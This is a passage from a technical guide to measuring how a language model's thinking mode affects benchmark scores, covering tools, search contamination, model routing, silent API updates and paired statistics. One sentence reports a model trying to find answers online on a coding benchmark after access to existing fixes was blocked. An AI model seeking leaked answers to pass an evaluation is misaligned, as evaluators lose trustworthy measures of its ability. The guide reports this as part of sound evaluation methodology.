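Scores with tools also depend on the program that runs the tools. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technique for managing long conversations raised the model's BrowseComp score from 51.4% to 67.6%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists an HLE score with tools of 60.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at max effort, nearly 12 points above the figure published three months earlier. The increase could come from a new search setup, a different selection of questions, or an update to the model, which was a preview in the earlier report.

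The gain from tools varies widely among models. In the HLE results below, the first three rows come from *DeepSeek-V3.2* and the last two from Tabbit, a website that reproduced Anthropic's release figures:

| Model | No tools | Tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 26.3% | 35.2% | 8.9 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
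| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 Thinking when neither used tools, but almost 10 points lower when both did. A comparison that gave tools to only one of them would be weak evidence of which model reasons better.

*AgentMath* (2025) lists AIME 2025 scores of 88.9% for OpenAI's o3 without tools and 98.4% with them. For o4-mini, the scores are 92.7% and 99.5%. Tools can also help without a thinking mode. GPT-4o solved 58.6% of the test tasks in *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) by reasoning in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's code interpreter.

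A test with tools may also give the model more room to reason. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on HLE with tools, it allowed up to 3 million tokens and compressed the conversation every 50,000, according to a web summary titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, and part of that gain could come from the extra reasoning.

### Arithmetic in code, planning in text

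A code interpreter could help by calculating accurately or by letting the model try a different kind of solution. The calculator in Wei and colleagues' experiment provided only accurate calculation, and it added little to PaLM's score.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to use Python while it reasoned and compared it with a text-only version on 512 difficult competition problems. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the Python version, and 1.8% only by the text-only version.

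To see whether calculation explained the gain, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how fully a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The Python version's advantage was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points on the problems that depended most on mathematical insight.

The models' solutions suggest why. Sometimes the models planned in text and used Python only for a tedious calculation. Other times, they turned an abstract problem into one that a program could search, or tested a guess on many examples before trying to prove it. A loop that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, but checking them one by one in text would exceed any practical token limit.

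These results don't isolate the effect of tools, because the Python version also had extra training. Success within 256 attempts is also weak evidence of how often a customer's single attempt would succeed. An evaluator could separate arithmetic from the other uses of tools more directly by testing the same model with no tools, with a calculator, and with a full interpreter.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested four problem types and found that code helped least on geometry, where the gain was small. It also found that models using code wrote shorter reasoning, typically a brief plan followed by a program. Tools can therefore reduce a model's reasoning tokens, because the program carries out steps that the model would otherwise write out in its chain of thought.

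More tool calls don't necessarily mean a larger gain. When Lin and Xu also rewarded the model for using Python earlier, it went from 1.3 rounds of code per problem to 3.3 on AIME 2025, and its first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. Its accuracy did not change significantly.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The models had to list every move in text and could not run code.

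Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, summarise the results of Apple researchers' puzzle tests, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. On small puzzles, models without thinking did as well as those with it, or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. The Apple researchers saw this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

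Khan and colleagues argue that the test measured the models' ability to write out long solutions. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 13 disks take 8,191. At about 8 tokens per move, the solution needs about 65,500 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. Even a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete all 8,191 moves correctly only 44% of the time.

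These objections are weaker for smaller puzzles. A ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or about 8,200 tokens, and a model with the same error rate would solve it perfectly 90% of the time. If a model fails at that size, it must make mistakes more often than Khan and colleagues' example assumes, or fail for some other reason.

Khan and colleagues then gave models a Python interpreter and tested them on River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. Using only text, o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle and one with 20 pairs and a four-person boat.

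GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, also solved the smaller puzzle with Python, but it failed the one with 20 pairs. It wrote a program based on a faulty strategy and did not notice that the solution broke the rules. o4-mini's first strategy was also faulty, but it used Python to simulate the moves, found the error and switched to a strategy that worked. o4-mini made better use of the results from the same kind of tool, but the evidence is a handful of runs with two different models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning.

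The Apple study compared models with thinking on and off but gave them no tools in either case, so its conclusions apply only to reasoning in text. A chain of thought did not enable those models to carry out long procedures. They failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt gave them the algorithm, which suggests that the problem was execution. The study does not show that the models couldn't devise a procedure.

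The Python results show that a model can fail a puzzle in text and still solve it with tools. But they don't show that its text reasoning was sound, because a program that searches every possible move replaces the reasoning the puzzle was meant to test. The model may also have remembered a standard solution to a famous puzzle. This distinction matters to an evaluator measuring reasoning, though not to a user who only wants the puzzle solved.

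### When the search finds the answer

Many benchmark questions and answers are on the public web, so a model with a search engine may find the answer instead of working it out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this problem into three levels. The search results may link to a site that hosts the benchmark, a page may contain the question or its source, or a page may contain both the question and the answer.

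One study tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open-weight search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 19% immediately before it found the page, counting turns with no answer yet as wrong, and 79% one turn later.

Search raised the agent's overall MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers. If it had answered them at its search-off accuracy, its overall score would have been about 5 points lower, so leaked answers could account for roughly a third of the gain from search. This estimate is probably too high, because legitimate searches would have helped with some of those questions.

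Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 HLE questions. They seem to have calculated this by comparing the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, with its score on those whose search results had no benchmark links, 20.8%. But only three of the 149 questions had leaked answers, so direct copying could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in question difficulty.

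A high leak rate does not necessarily mean a large gain either. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and already 97% without it.

Contamination distorts the measured gain from a thinking mode most when it differs between the two runs being compared. Even after Sun and colleagues blocked access to the existing fixes in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

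An evaluator can look for leaks in the search logs in three ways:

- **Addresses:** search for the benchmark's name and for known hosts, such as dataset libraries and exam-preparation sites. This misses copies on other sites, and a link does not prove that the page gave the answer.
- **Matching text:** find the longest passage that a page shares with the question, relative to the question's length. This misses reworded copies.
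- **A language model as judge:** ask whether the page gives the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' checks, this found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms.

For Claude Mythos Preview's HLE run, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaked answers, had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked answers wrong when a leak was confirmed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes its HLE blocklist, so other evaluators can reuse it.

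Marking leaked answers as wrong can overcorrect, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. If the thinking-on run found more leaks, it would lose more points. A fairer method is to block the pages where either run found leaked answers and rerun the affected questions in both modes.

### Controlling tool use

The simplest control is to disable tools in both runs. The difference in accuracy then measures reasoning without tools, and search contamination can't affect it. But the result may not apply to a product that uses tools, as the AIME scores for gpt-oss show. Some benchmarks, including most tests of software repair, don't make sense without tools.

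If both runs have tools, the evaluator can give them the same budget, such as 20 calls per question, but the limit can still affect one run more than the other. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks described above, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at another setting. With a limit of 20, it would typically finish at low effort but often run out at the other setting. One call can also contain several operations, so equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal work. The evaluator should report how often each run reached the limit, and repeat the test with a higher limit if the thinking-on run reached it often.

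By logging every tool call, its result and its cost, researchers can see where the runs diverged, for example because the thinking-off run never used the interpreter or because its searches failed when the site was down. They can't tell from the logs what would have happened with different calls. Comparing only the questions on which both runs used a tool would introduce a bias, because the model is likely to call tools on different kinds of questions in each mode. Some commercial research agents are difficult to log because they return a final report and a list of links but not the full series of searches.

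The evaluator can also save tool results and replay them. In the simplest version, a program stores the result of each search and returns it whenever either run repeats the query. This prevents changes on the web from affecting the comparison, but it doesn't help when the runs use different queries, which they often will.

A stricter version turns tools off and puts the same saved documents in the thinking-on and thinking-off prompts. Suppose a model with thinking off scores 50% using documents from its thinking-off searches and 62% using those from the thinking-on run. Better searching then accounts for 12 points of the thinking mode's gain, at least when the model reads the documents without thinking. Repeating the test with thinking on would show whether the better documents help by the same amount.

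Replay prevents the model from following up on what it reads, which may be where thinking helps most. It can also be hard to do through a closed API, because recent Claude models may reject a conversation with an edited tool result. Starting a new conversation with the documents in the prompt avoids the rejection, but the model then reads them as text from the user rather than as results of its own search.

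## Different weights, routing and updates behind one model name

Comparing thinking and non-thinking scores isolates the effect of reasoning only if the same weights produced both. Some companies release separately trained thinking and non-thinking models, and some products pick a model for each request. Even when the weights are the same, training affects how well a model answers without thinking, which changes the size of the gap. In tests of open-weight models that used the same weights in both modes, thinking changed accuracy by −8 to +41 points.

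### Hybrid, paired and routed models

With a hybrid model such as Qwen3-8B, the thinking switch changes the prompt but not the weights. Anything else bundled with thinking mode can still affect the score, but an evaluator who runs the model directly can hold it fixed.

Alibaba released Qwen3 as a hybrid in April 2025 but switched to separate thinking and non-thinking models three months later. Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts open-weight models, quotes the Qwen team as deciding to train "Instruct and Thinking models separately so we can get the best quality possible". "Instruct" is a common label for a model trained to follow instructions, here one without a thinking mode. The Qwen team also announced in its documentation that single-mode models were "coming back".

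In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison called the split into separate thinking and Instruct models a reversal. He found that the new thinking model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than its Instruct counterpart, but the reasoning, the separate training or chance could explain one bad drawing. Alibaba later returned to hybrid models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which has both modes.

The Allen Institute for AI also publishes separate Think and Instruct versions of its OLMo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), each version has its own fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning (training on better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning.

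A single download can also contain different weights for each mode. *Path-Lock Expert* describes a model with two alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a thinking switch that selects between them. An evaluator who changed only that switch would also be changing part of the model.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT chose between models automatically. The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked one based on factors such as how difficult the conversation was and whether it needed tools. Users could also influence the choice by asking the model to think hard.

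Suppose the fast model alone would answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The router sends 40 of them to the reasoning model, which gets 12 more right than the fast model would have, so the product scores 62%. The 12-point gain depends partly on which questions the router chose and could change if OpenAI retrained the router. Comparing accuracy on those 40 questions with accuracy on the other 60 would be even less informative, because the router tends to send harder questions to the reasoning model.

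| Comparison | Example | Same weights? | What can affect the gap besides reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model, thinking on and off | Qwen3-8B | Yes | Settings |
| One model with an expert for each mode | Path-Lock Expert | Partly | Settings, training |
| Two models released as a pair | Qwen3-2507, OLMo 3 | No | Settings, training |
| Product with a router | ChatGPT at the GPT-5 launch | Depends on the request | Settings, training, the router's choices |

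### How much of a pair's gap comes from training

Wang and colleagues compared hybrid and separate training directly. They started with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, meaning the model before any training to follow instructions, and made three models from it with 80,000 maths examples each. One learned from long chains of thought, one from short solutions, and one from a mixture. These were their scores on MATH-500:

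| Training examples | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought | 86.7% | Not tested |
| Short solutions | Not tested | 53.1% |
| Both | 86.1% | 77.4% |

If a company released the two single-mode models as a pair, thinking would appear to add 33.6 points. Turning on thinking in the hybrid adds only 8.7 points. The thinking-on scores are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between these gains comes from the thinking-off scores. The hybrid had learned from long chains of thought, and its thinking-off answers still contained a lot of reasoning, averaging 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the model trained on short solutions.

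The pair's 33.6-point gap includes the benefit of training on long chains as well as the benefit of reasoning. The hybrid's 8.7-point gap leaves out much of the benefit of reasoning because the model reasons in both runs. The two gaps were closer on AIME 2024, at 31.0 points for the pair and 24.3 for the hybrid, whose thinking-off answers averaged only 854 tokens there.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares five released pairs of models, including Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The thinking models did better on tasks that required extended reasoning, but not on pattern matching. Since the models in each pair had different training, the results don't show how much of the advantage came from reasoning during the test.

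The paper also compares a reasoning version of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano with its base version, but doesn't count them as a clean pair. A base model may fail a question because it doesn't follow the instructions or use the required answer format, so some of the gain over a base model can come from ordinary instruction training.

### When training weakens the baseline

Teaching a model both modes can also lower its thinking-off score. Wang and colleagues applied their revised recipe, which teaches thinking before switching, to three models. The table compares the resulting hybrids with the ordinary Instruct versions on MATH-500:

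| Model | Ordinary Instruct version | Hybrid, thinking off | Hybrid, thinking on | Gain over thinking off | Gain over Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 63.6% | 86.5% | 22.9 points | 11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 49.9% | 80.5% | 30.5 points | 31.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 67.8% | 92.5% | 24.7 points | 12.5 points |

For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, turning on thinking appears to add 24.7 points. But the hybrid with thinking on scores 12.5 points higher than the ordinary (Instruct) version, so about half of the apparent gain exists because the hybrid scores below the Instruct version when thinking is off. Llama had no such drop. The Qwen result is less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same Instruct model 59.9% on MATH-500, below the hybrid's thinking-off score. The Instruct versions were also trained on different data, so adding a thinking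 mode may not be the cause of the lower scores.

The order of training examples also affects the thinking-off baseline. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 long chains of thought and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions. Before this training, its thinking-off score on school maths problems was 68.3%. With equal numbers of each type, the score fell to 64.0% when the short solutions came last and rose to 71.7% when the two types alternated, a difference of almost 8 points from changing only the order.

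Adding short solutions also made the thinking mode slightly worse. With four long chains for every short solution, the model solved 22.4% of a set of olympiad-level problems in thinking mode, compared with 19.9% at the opposite ratio. Across all 21 combinations of ratio and order, the correlation between the two modes' scores was −0.58. These results are consistent with the Qwen team's reason for separating the modes, although the effect was small and the experiment used only one small model.

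An evaluator can check for a weak baseline by comparing the model's thinking-off score with the score of a similar model that has no thinking mode. If the thinking-off score is much lower, some of the gain from turning thinking on may only make up for non-thinking ability the model lost in training. A customer who already uses the hybrid model still gets the full gain, but a customer choosing between models should compare the hybrid with the best non-thinking alternative.

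### The same weights on different tasks

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested how well open-weight models handle individual characters. The tasks included counting letters and recognising palindromes, which read the same forwards and backwards. Both modes used a temperature of 0. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored as follows:

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
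|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0% | 100.0% | +2.0 points |
| Say whether a string contains a letter | 98.1% | 99.0% | +0.9 points |
| Find the longest string | 97.5% | 96.5% | −1.0 points |
| Recognise a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 points |
| Count the edits between two strings | 32.8% | 29.8% | −3.0 points |
| Extract text by character position | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

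The palindrome result is unlikely to be due to chance. With thinking off, the model got about 55 of the 800 strings right that it got wrong with thinking on, while the reverse happened for only about 2. It recognised 91% of the true palindromes with thinking off and 77% with thinking on.

Larni and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can interfere with an easy decision. But the effect of thinking depended on the prompt, lowering accuracy by 8.0 points with one solved example and raising it by 3.6 points with none. The examples gave answers without showing any working, which may have led the model to reason less carefully. An evaluator could check this by comparing the reasoning with and without the examples.

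The token limits also differed, at 2,048 with thinking off and 8,192 with thinking on. That probably doesn't explain the loss, because the thinking-on run had the higher limit and all its answers were readable. The required format had room only for the answer, which should have made thinking more useful.

For Gemma 4 31B, the two modes' scores were nearly identical on the four easier tasks. But the study recorded zero thinking tokens for Gemma on every task, so the model may never have used its thinking mode. Alternatively, the software may have failed to record the tokens, since it also recorded zero on several tasks for gpt-oss-20b, which the study ran only as a thinking model. The result is therefore weak evidence that thinking makes no difference for Gemma.

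A large gap between modes can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1-32B always reasons, and its "non-thinking" configuration only turned off the separate accounting of that reasoning. The model found the longest string 43.3% of the time in this configuration and 99.8% of the time in its thinking configuration. Across all six tasks, 38% of answers were unreadable in the non-thinking configuration and 3% in the thinking one, so the 56-point gap probably comes largely from how the software handled the output. Larni and colleagues report the non-thinking configuration separately.

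Thinking can have very different effects on the same questions, depending on the task. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-32B 2,417 questions that require several facts. In one task, the prompt supplied the intermediate questions and answers, and the model only had to identify which steps depended on which. Thinking raised its score from 0.985 to 0.992, a gain of 0.007 out of the 0.015 that separated it from a perfect score of 1.

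In another task, the model also had to answer the intermediate questions using a set of paragraphs. The score for those answers rose 16 points, from 0.419 to 0.579. This score measures word overlap with the reference answer, so part of the gain could come from different wording. Qwen3-8B scored 0.504 without thinking, higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the score doesn't track ability closely.

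Gains are larger in competition maths, which uses a simpler measure, the share of correct final answers. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues measured a 39-point gain for Qwen3-8B, and the gains were similar for Qwen3-4B (41.0 points) and Qwen3-14B (38.3 points).

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that thinking changed accuracy by no more than 2 points when Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 predicted how individual people would answer a survey. The predictions took 3 to 21 times as long with thinking. A longer chain of thought may not help much if the prompt doesn't contain enough information about the person.

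### From open models to closed ones

An evaluator can't turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, but could estimate the effect of thinking from an open-weight model. That estimate is reliable only if the two models are similar in several ways.

The models would need similar training. As described earlier, the same Qwen model had a gap of 3.7 points on science and maths questions with one training recipe and 24.1 points with another. Vendors of closed models don't publish enough about their training for an evaluator to tell which open-weight model is the best match.

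Model size may also matter. The same-weights results above come from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading closed models are probably much larger. The gain on AIME changed little between 4 and 14 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict the gain in a model many times larger.

A benchmark also needs to be about equally difficult for both models. Qwen3-8B had plenty of room to improve on AIME, but in Fan's test, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of a set of AIME problems without thinking, so thinking could have added at most 3.8 points. An evaluator could choose harder problems for the closed model so that its thinking-off score matched the open model's, but evaluators can't get that score from the newest closed models.

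Finally, the default settings would need to match. An open-weight model might run at temperature 0 with an 8,192-token limit, while the closed model uses an undisclosed temperature and a much higher token limit.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, compare models more directly. They ran three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off to study how much models rely on sources that report impossible statistics. The size and direction of thinking's effect differed between models. Their main measure is trust in a source, not accuracy, but the result is a reason not to predict thinking's effect in one model from its effect in another.

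Findings about which types of task benefit from thinking are more likely to carry over to other models than findings about the exact gain. Reasoning gave large gains on competition maths to both the open Qwen3 models and Grok-4.1, the closed model that Salah and Muneer tested, so it is reasonable to expect thinking to help other models on maths problems that they usually fail without it. These results don't justify assigning a closed model a gain of 40 points, or assuming that it would lose accuracy on palindromes because Qwen3.6-27B did.

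### Updates that keep the same name

A vendor can change a system between two runs without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its coding product, in March and April 2026:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort went from high to medium | Users reported that the product seemed less intelligent |
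| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of the model's text | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic announced the first change inside the product. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the second, and its initial tests missed the harm from the third. None of the changes affected the API. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and again in late March could have blamed the model for a lower score caused by the effort setting or the missing reasoning.

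APIs can change too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

If the two modes are run at different times, a model update between the runs can look like an effect of thinking. Suppose a model scores 40% with thinking off and 75% with it on. If an update adds 5 points to both modes between the runs, the evaluator will measure 40% and then 80%, and report a gain of 40 points instead of 35. Alternating thinking-on and thinking-off requests avoids this error, because the update then affects both modes about equally. But if the update changes only one mode, the measured gain will be an average of the gains before and after the update.

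### Testing whether an API has changed

Statistical tests can detect some updates that a vendor doesn't announce. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed one that sends the letter "x", requests a single token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

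S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose two tokens have averages of −0.70 and −1.10 in March and −0.90 and −1.00 in April. The absolute differences are 0.20 and 0.10, so S is 0.15.

To judge whether an S of 0.15 is large, the test pools the March and April responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If only 1% of these splits produce a value of at least 0.15, the difference between the months is probably not due to chance.

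Chauvin and colleagues used S to monitor 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. Using a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, they flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Still, the result shows why evaluators have more control over an open-weight model they download than over a hosted copy.

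The test works only if the API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. OpenAI's GPT-6 models return them only when reasoning effort is set to "none", so the test can't monitor these models with thinking on.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from the output alone. They look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then change the output. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal logits each have a 50% chance. If an update raises one logit by 0.02, that token's chance rises to 88%. At temperature 1, it would rise only to 50.5%.

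The test finds its prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different first tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the APIs tested. But recent Claude models and GPT-6 models with thinking on don't let users lower the temperature. With thinking on, the first visible token also depends on a hidden chain of thought that can differ each time, which would make small changes harder to detect.

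A simpler option is to repeat a fixed set of questions. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues compared their log-probability test with one that tracked accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They altered five small models and measured how well each test separated altered from unaltered versions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The log-probability test scored 0.915 and the algebra test 0.878. Hourly checks would cost an estimated $332 a year with the algebra test and $0.14 with the log-probability test, but the algebra test doesn't need log probabilities. An evaluator could run a similar test in each mode before and after the main experiment.

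For hosted open-weight models, the evaluator can also compare the API with a downloaded copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by checking where the API's responses rank among the copy's responses. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test can detect a provider that replaces some responses with those of a compressed model. It can't check a closed model, because the evaluator has no copy to download.

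None of these tests can show whether a closed model uses the same weights with thinking on and off. They compare responses to identical requests, and turning thinking on changes the request, so the responses would probably differ even if the weights were the same.

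## What tests through a closed API can establish

Evaluators can precisely measure how much turning on a closed model's thinking mode changes its score, even if they can't confirm that the weights stay the same. To estimate how much of that change comes from reasoning, they must also assume a limit on how much the other differences between the modes could affect the score. In the example below, turning thinking on adds 14.1 points. If the uncontrolled differences change that figure by no more than 4 points in either direction, reasoning adds between 3 and 25 points.

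### Planning the test

Before any results come in, the evaluator should write down one claim to test, such as "turning thinking on raises this model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, without tools, at high effort", along with the scoring rules, the number of runs and the main comparison. Five effort levels give ten pairs to compare, and if effort made no difference, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public comparison of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 possible comparisons.

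In *The Price of Thinking*, a small study of Claude Sonnet 5, Moon (2026) fixed the prompt, the program for reading answers, the outcome categories and the statistical methods before looking at any results. Moon sent the model each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems ten times, five with effort set to high and five with no effort level specified. The whole project, including smaller tests of other models, cost about $33.

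The high setting is Sonnet 5's default, and Anthropic states that setting it explicitly produces exactly the same behaviour as omitting it. Moon's experiment therefore works as a null test, which checks whether a method finds differences where none should exist. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher with the explicit setting, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 4.7, so the test detected no difference in accuracy. But the explicit requests cost 15% more on average, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

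Moon treats the two requests as different products. Chance or request order seems a more likely explanation for the difference between them, because the median costs were almost equal and the explicit request always entered the queue first. Moon acknowledges that the fixed order could have affected the results. An evaluator can avoid this problem by randomizing which mode goes first for each question.

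The evaluator then runs the same questions under every combination of settings the API allows. A short pilot can show whether the settings take effect and whether the scores have room to rise. For example, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks, after checking that each level produced a different API request. The scores were the same at every level because the model already had full marks. One task had seemed to leave room for improvement, but its two missing marks came from errors in the grading program.

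### Recording what happened

Besides the token counts, tool calls and stop reasons mentioned earlier, the evaluator should log the name of the model that answered each request. The evaluator should also assign each response one outcome: right, wrong, cut off, refused, no readable answer or technical failure. Moon used a similar list without a separate category for refusals, and kept every paid attempt in the totals. Leaving out the failures would bias the comparison in favor of whichever mode failed more often.

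Answers from a fallback model should be labeled separately. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Fable 5.1, it let requests that triggered a safety filter go to an older Claude Opus model, which produced about 4% of the output tokens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators of the earlier Claude Fable 5 wanted a "pure" score for Fable alone, while others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. An evaluator who logs which model answered each request can report both.

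Limits on time and money can also cut a run short. Sun and colleagues followed SWE-Bench Pro's rule that a run costing more than $5 counts as a failure, even if it repaired the software. Higher effort costs more, so this rule can lower the high-effort score by counting solved tasks as failures.

### A paired comparison

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once in each mode, with these results:

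| | Right with thinking off | Wrong with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with thinking on** | 90 | 40 |
| **Wrong with thinking on** | 12 | 56 |

The model gets 130 of 198 questions right with thinking on (65.7%) and 102 with it off (51.5%). It gets 40 questions right only with thinking on and 12 right only with it off, so the mode effect is (40 − 12) ÷ 198 = 14.1 points. Only these 52 questions contribute to the difference.

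The next step is to calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference on each question. With b questions right only with thinking on, c right only with thinking off, and n questions in total:

Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error here is √(52 − 3.96) ÷ 198, or 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7.3 to 21.0 points.

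An evaluator with only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent, which gives a wider interval of 4.5 to 23.7. Pairing narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both modes, and that shared variation cancels out.

Chance alone would split the 52 questions at least as unevenly as 40 to 12 about once in 8,000 attempts, according to an exact McNemar test. Sun and colleagues used this test to compare the original and corrected versions of SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6-terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash each scored 11.4 points lower on the corrected version, but the changes came from only nine and seven tasks, respectively, so neither drop was statistically significant.

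The counts also show losses that an average hides. When Sun and colleagues raised the effort of Inkling, an open-weight model, from low to medium, it solved 21 new GPQA questions but failed all four attempts at five it had solved before, for a net gain of 16. Such reversals don't prove that the extra effort did harm, since in a separate set of repeated coding runs they were about as common as chance would predict.

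### How many runs to make

One run of 198 questions can miss a gain that matters. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time:

Detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²ₒₙ ÷ K + σ²ₒ ÷ K) ÷ n)

K is the number of runs per question in each mode. The two σ² terms are the random variation between repeated answers with thinking on and off, and ω² is the variation between questions in the true gain. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/9, and 198 questions, the results are:

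| Runs per question in each mode | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points |
| Unlimited | 6.6 points |

Repeating the test any number of times doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7.0 points higher on this benchmark with thinking at high effort than with thinking off. Under Miller's values, a single run would probably fail to detect a gain of that size, although the scores of a model that gets over 80% of the questions right should vary less than those values assume.

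Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions, so the evaluator should average them first, then calculate the interval from the 198 averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining averaging with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. Questions that share a passage also need to be treated as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups made the standard error three times as large.

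Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for asking each question repeatedly to reduce noise, even where an API allows it. Miller points out that a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce.

Published standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation methods understate them by 40% to 60%. If the standard error of 3.5 points above were half the true value, the interval would run from 0.4 to 27.9 points.

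### Allowing for the rest of the bundle

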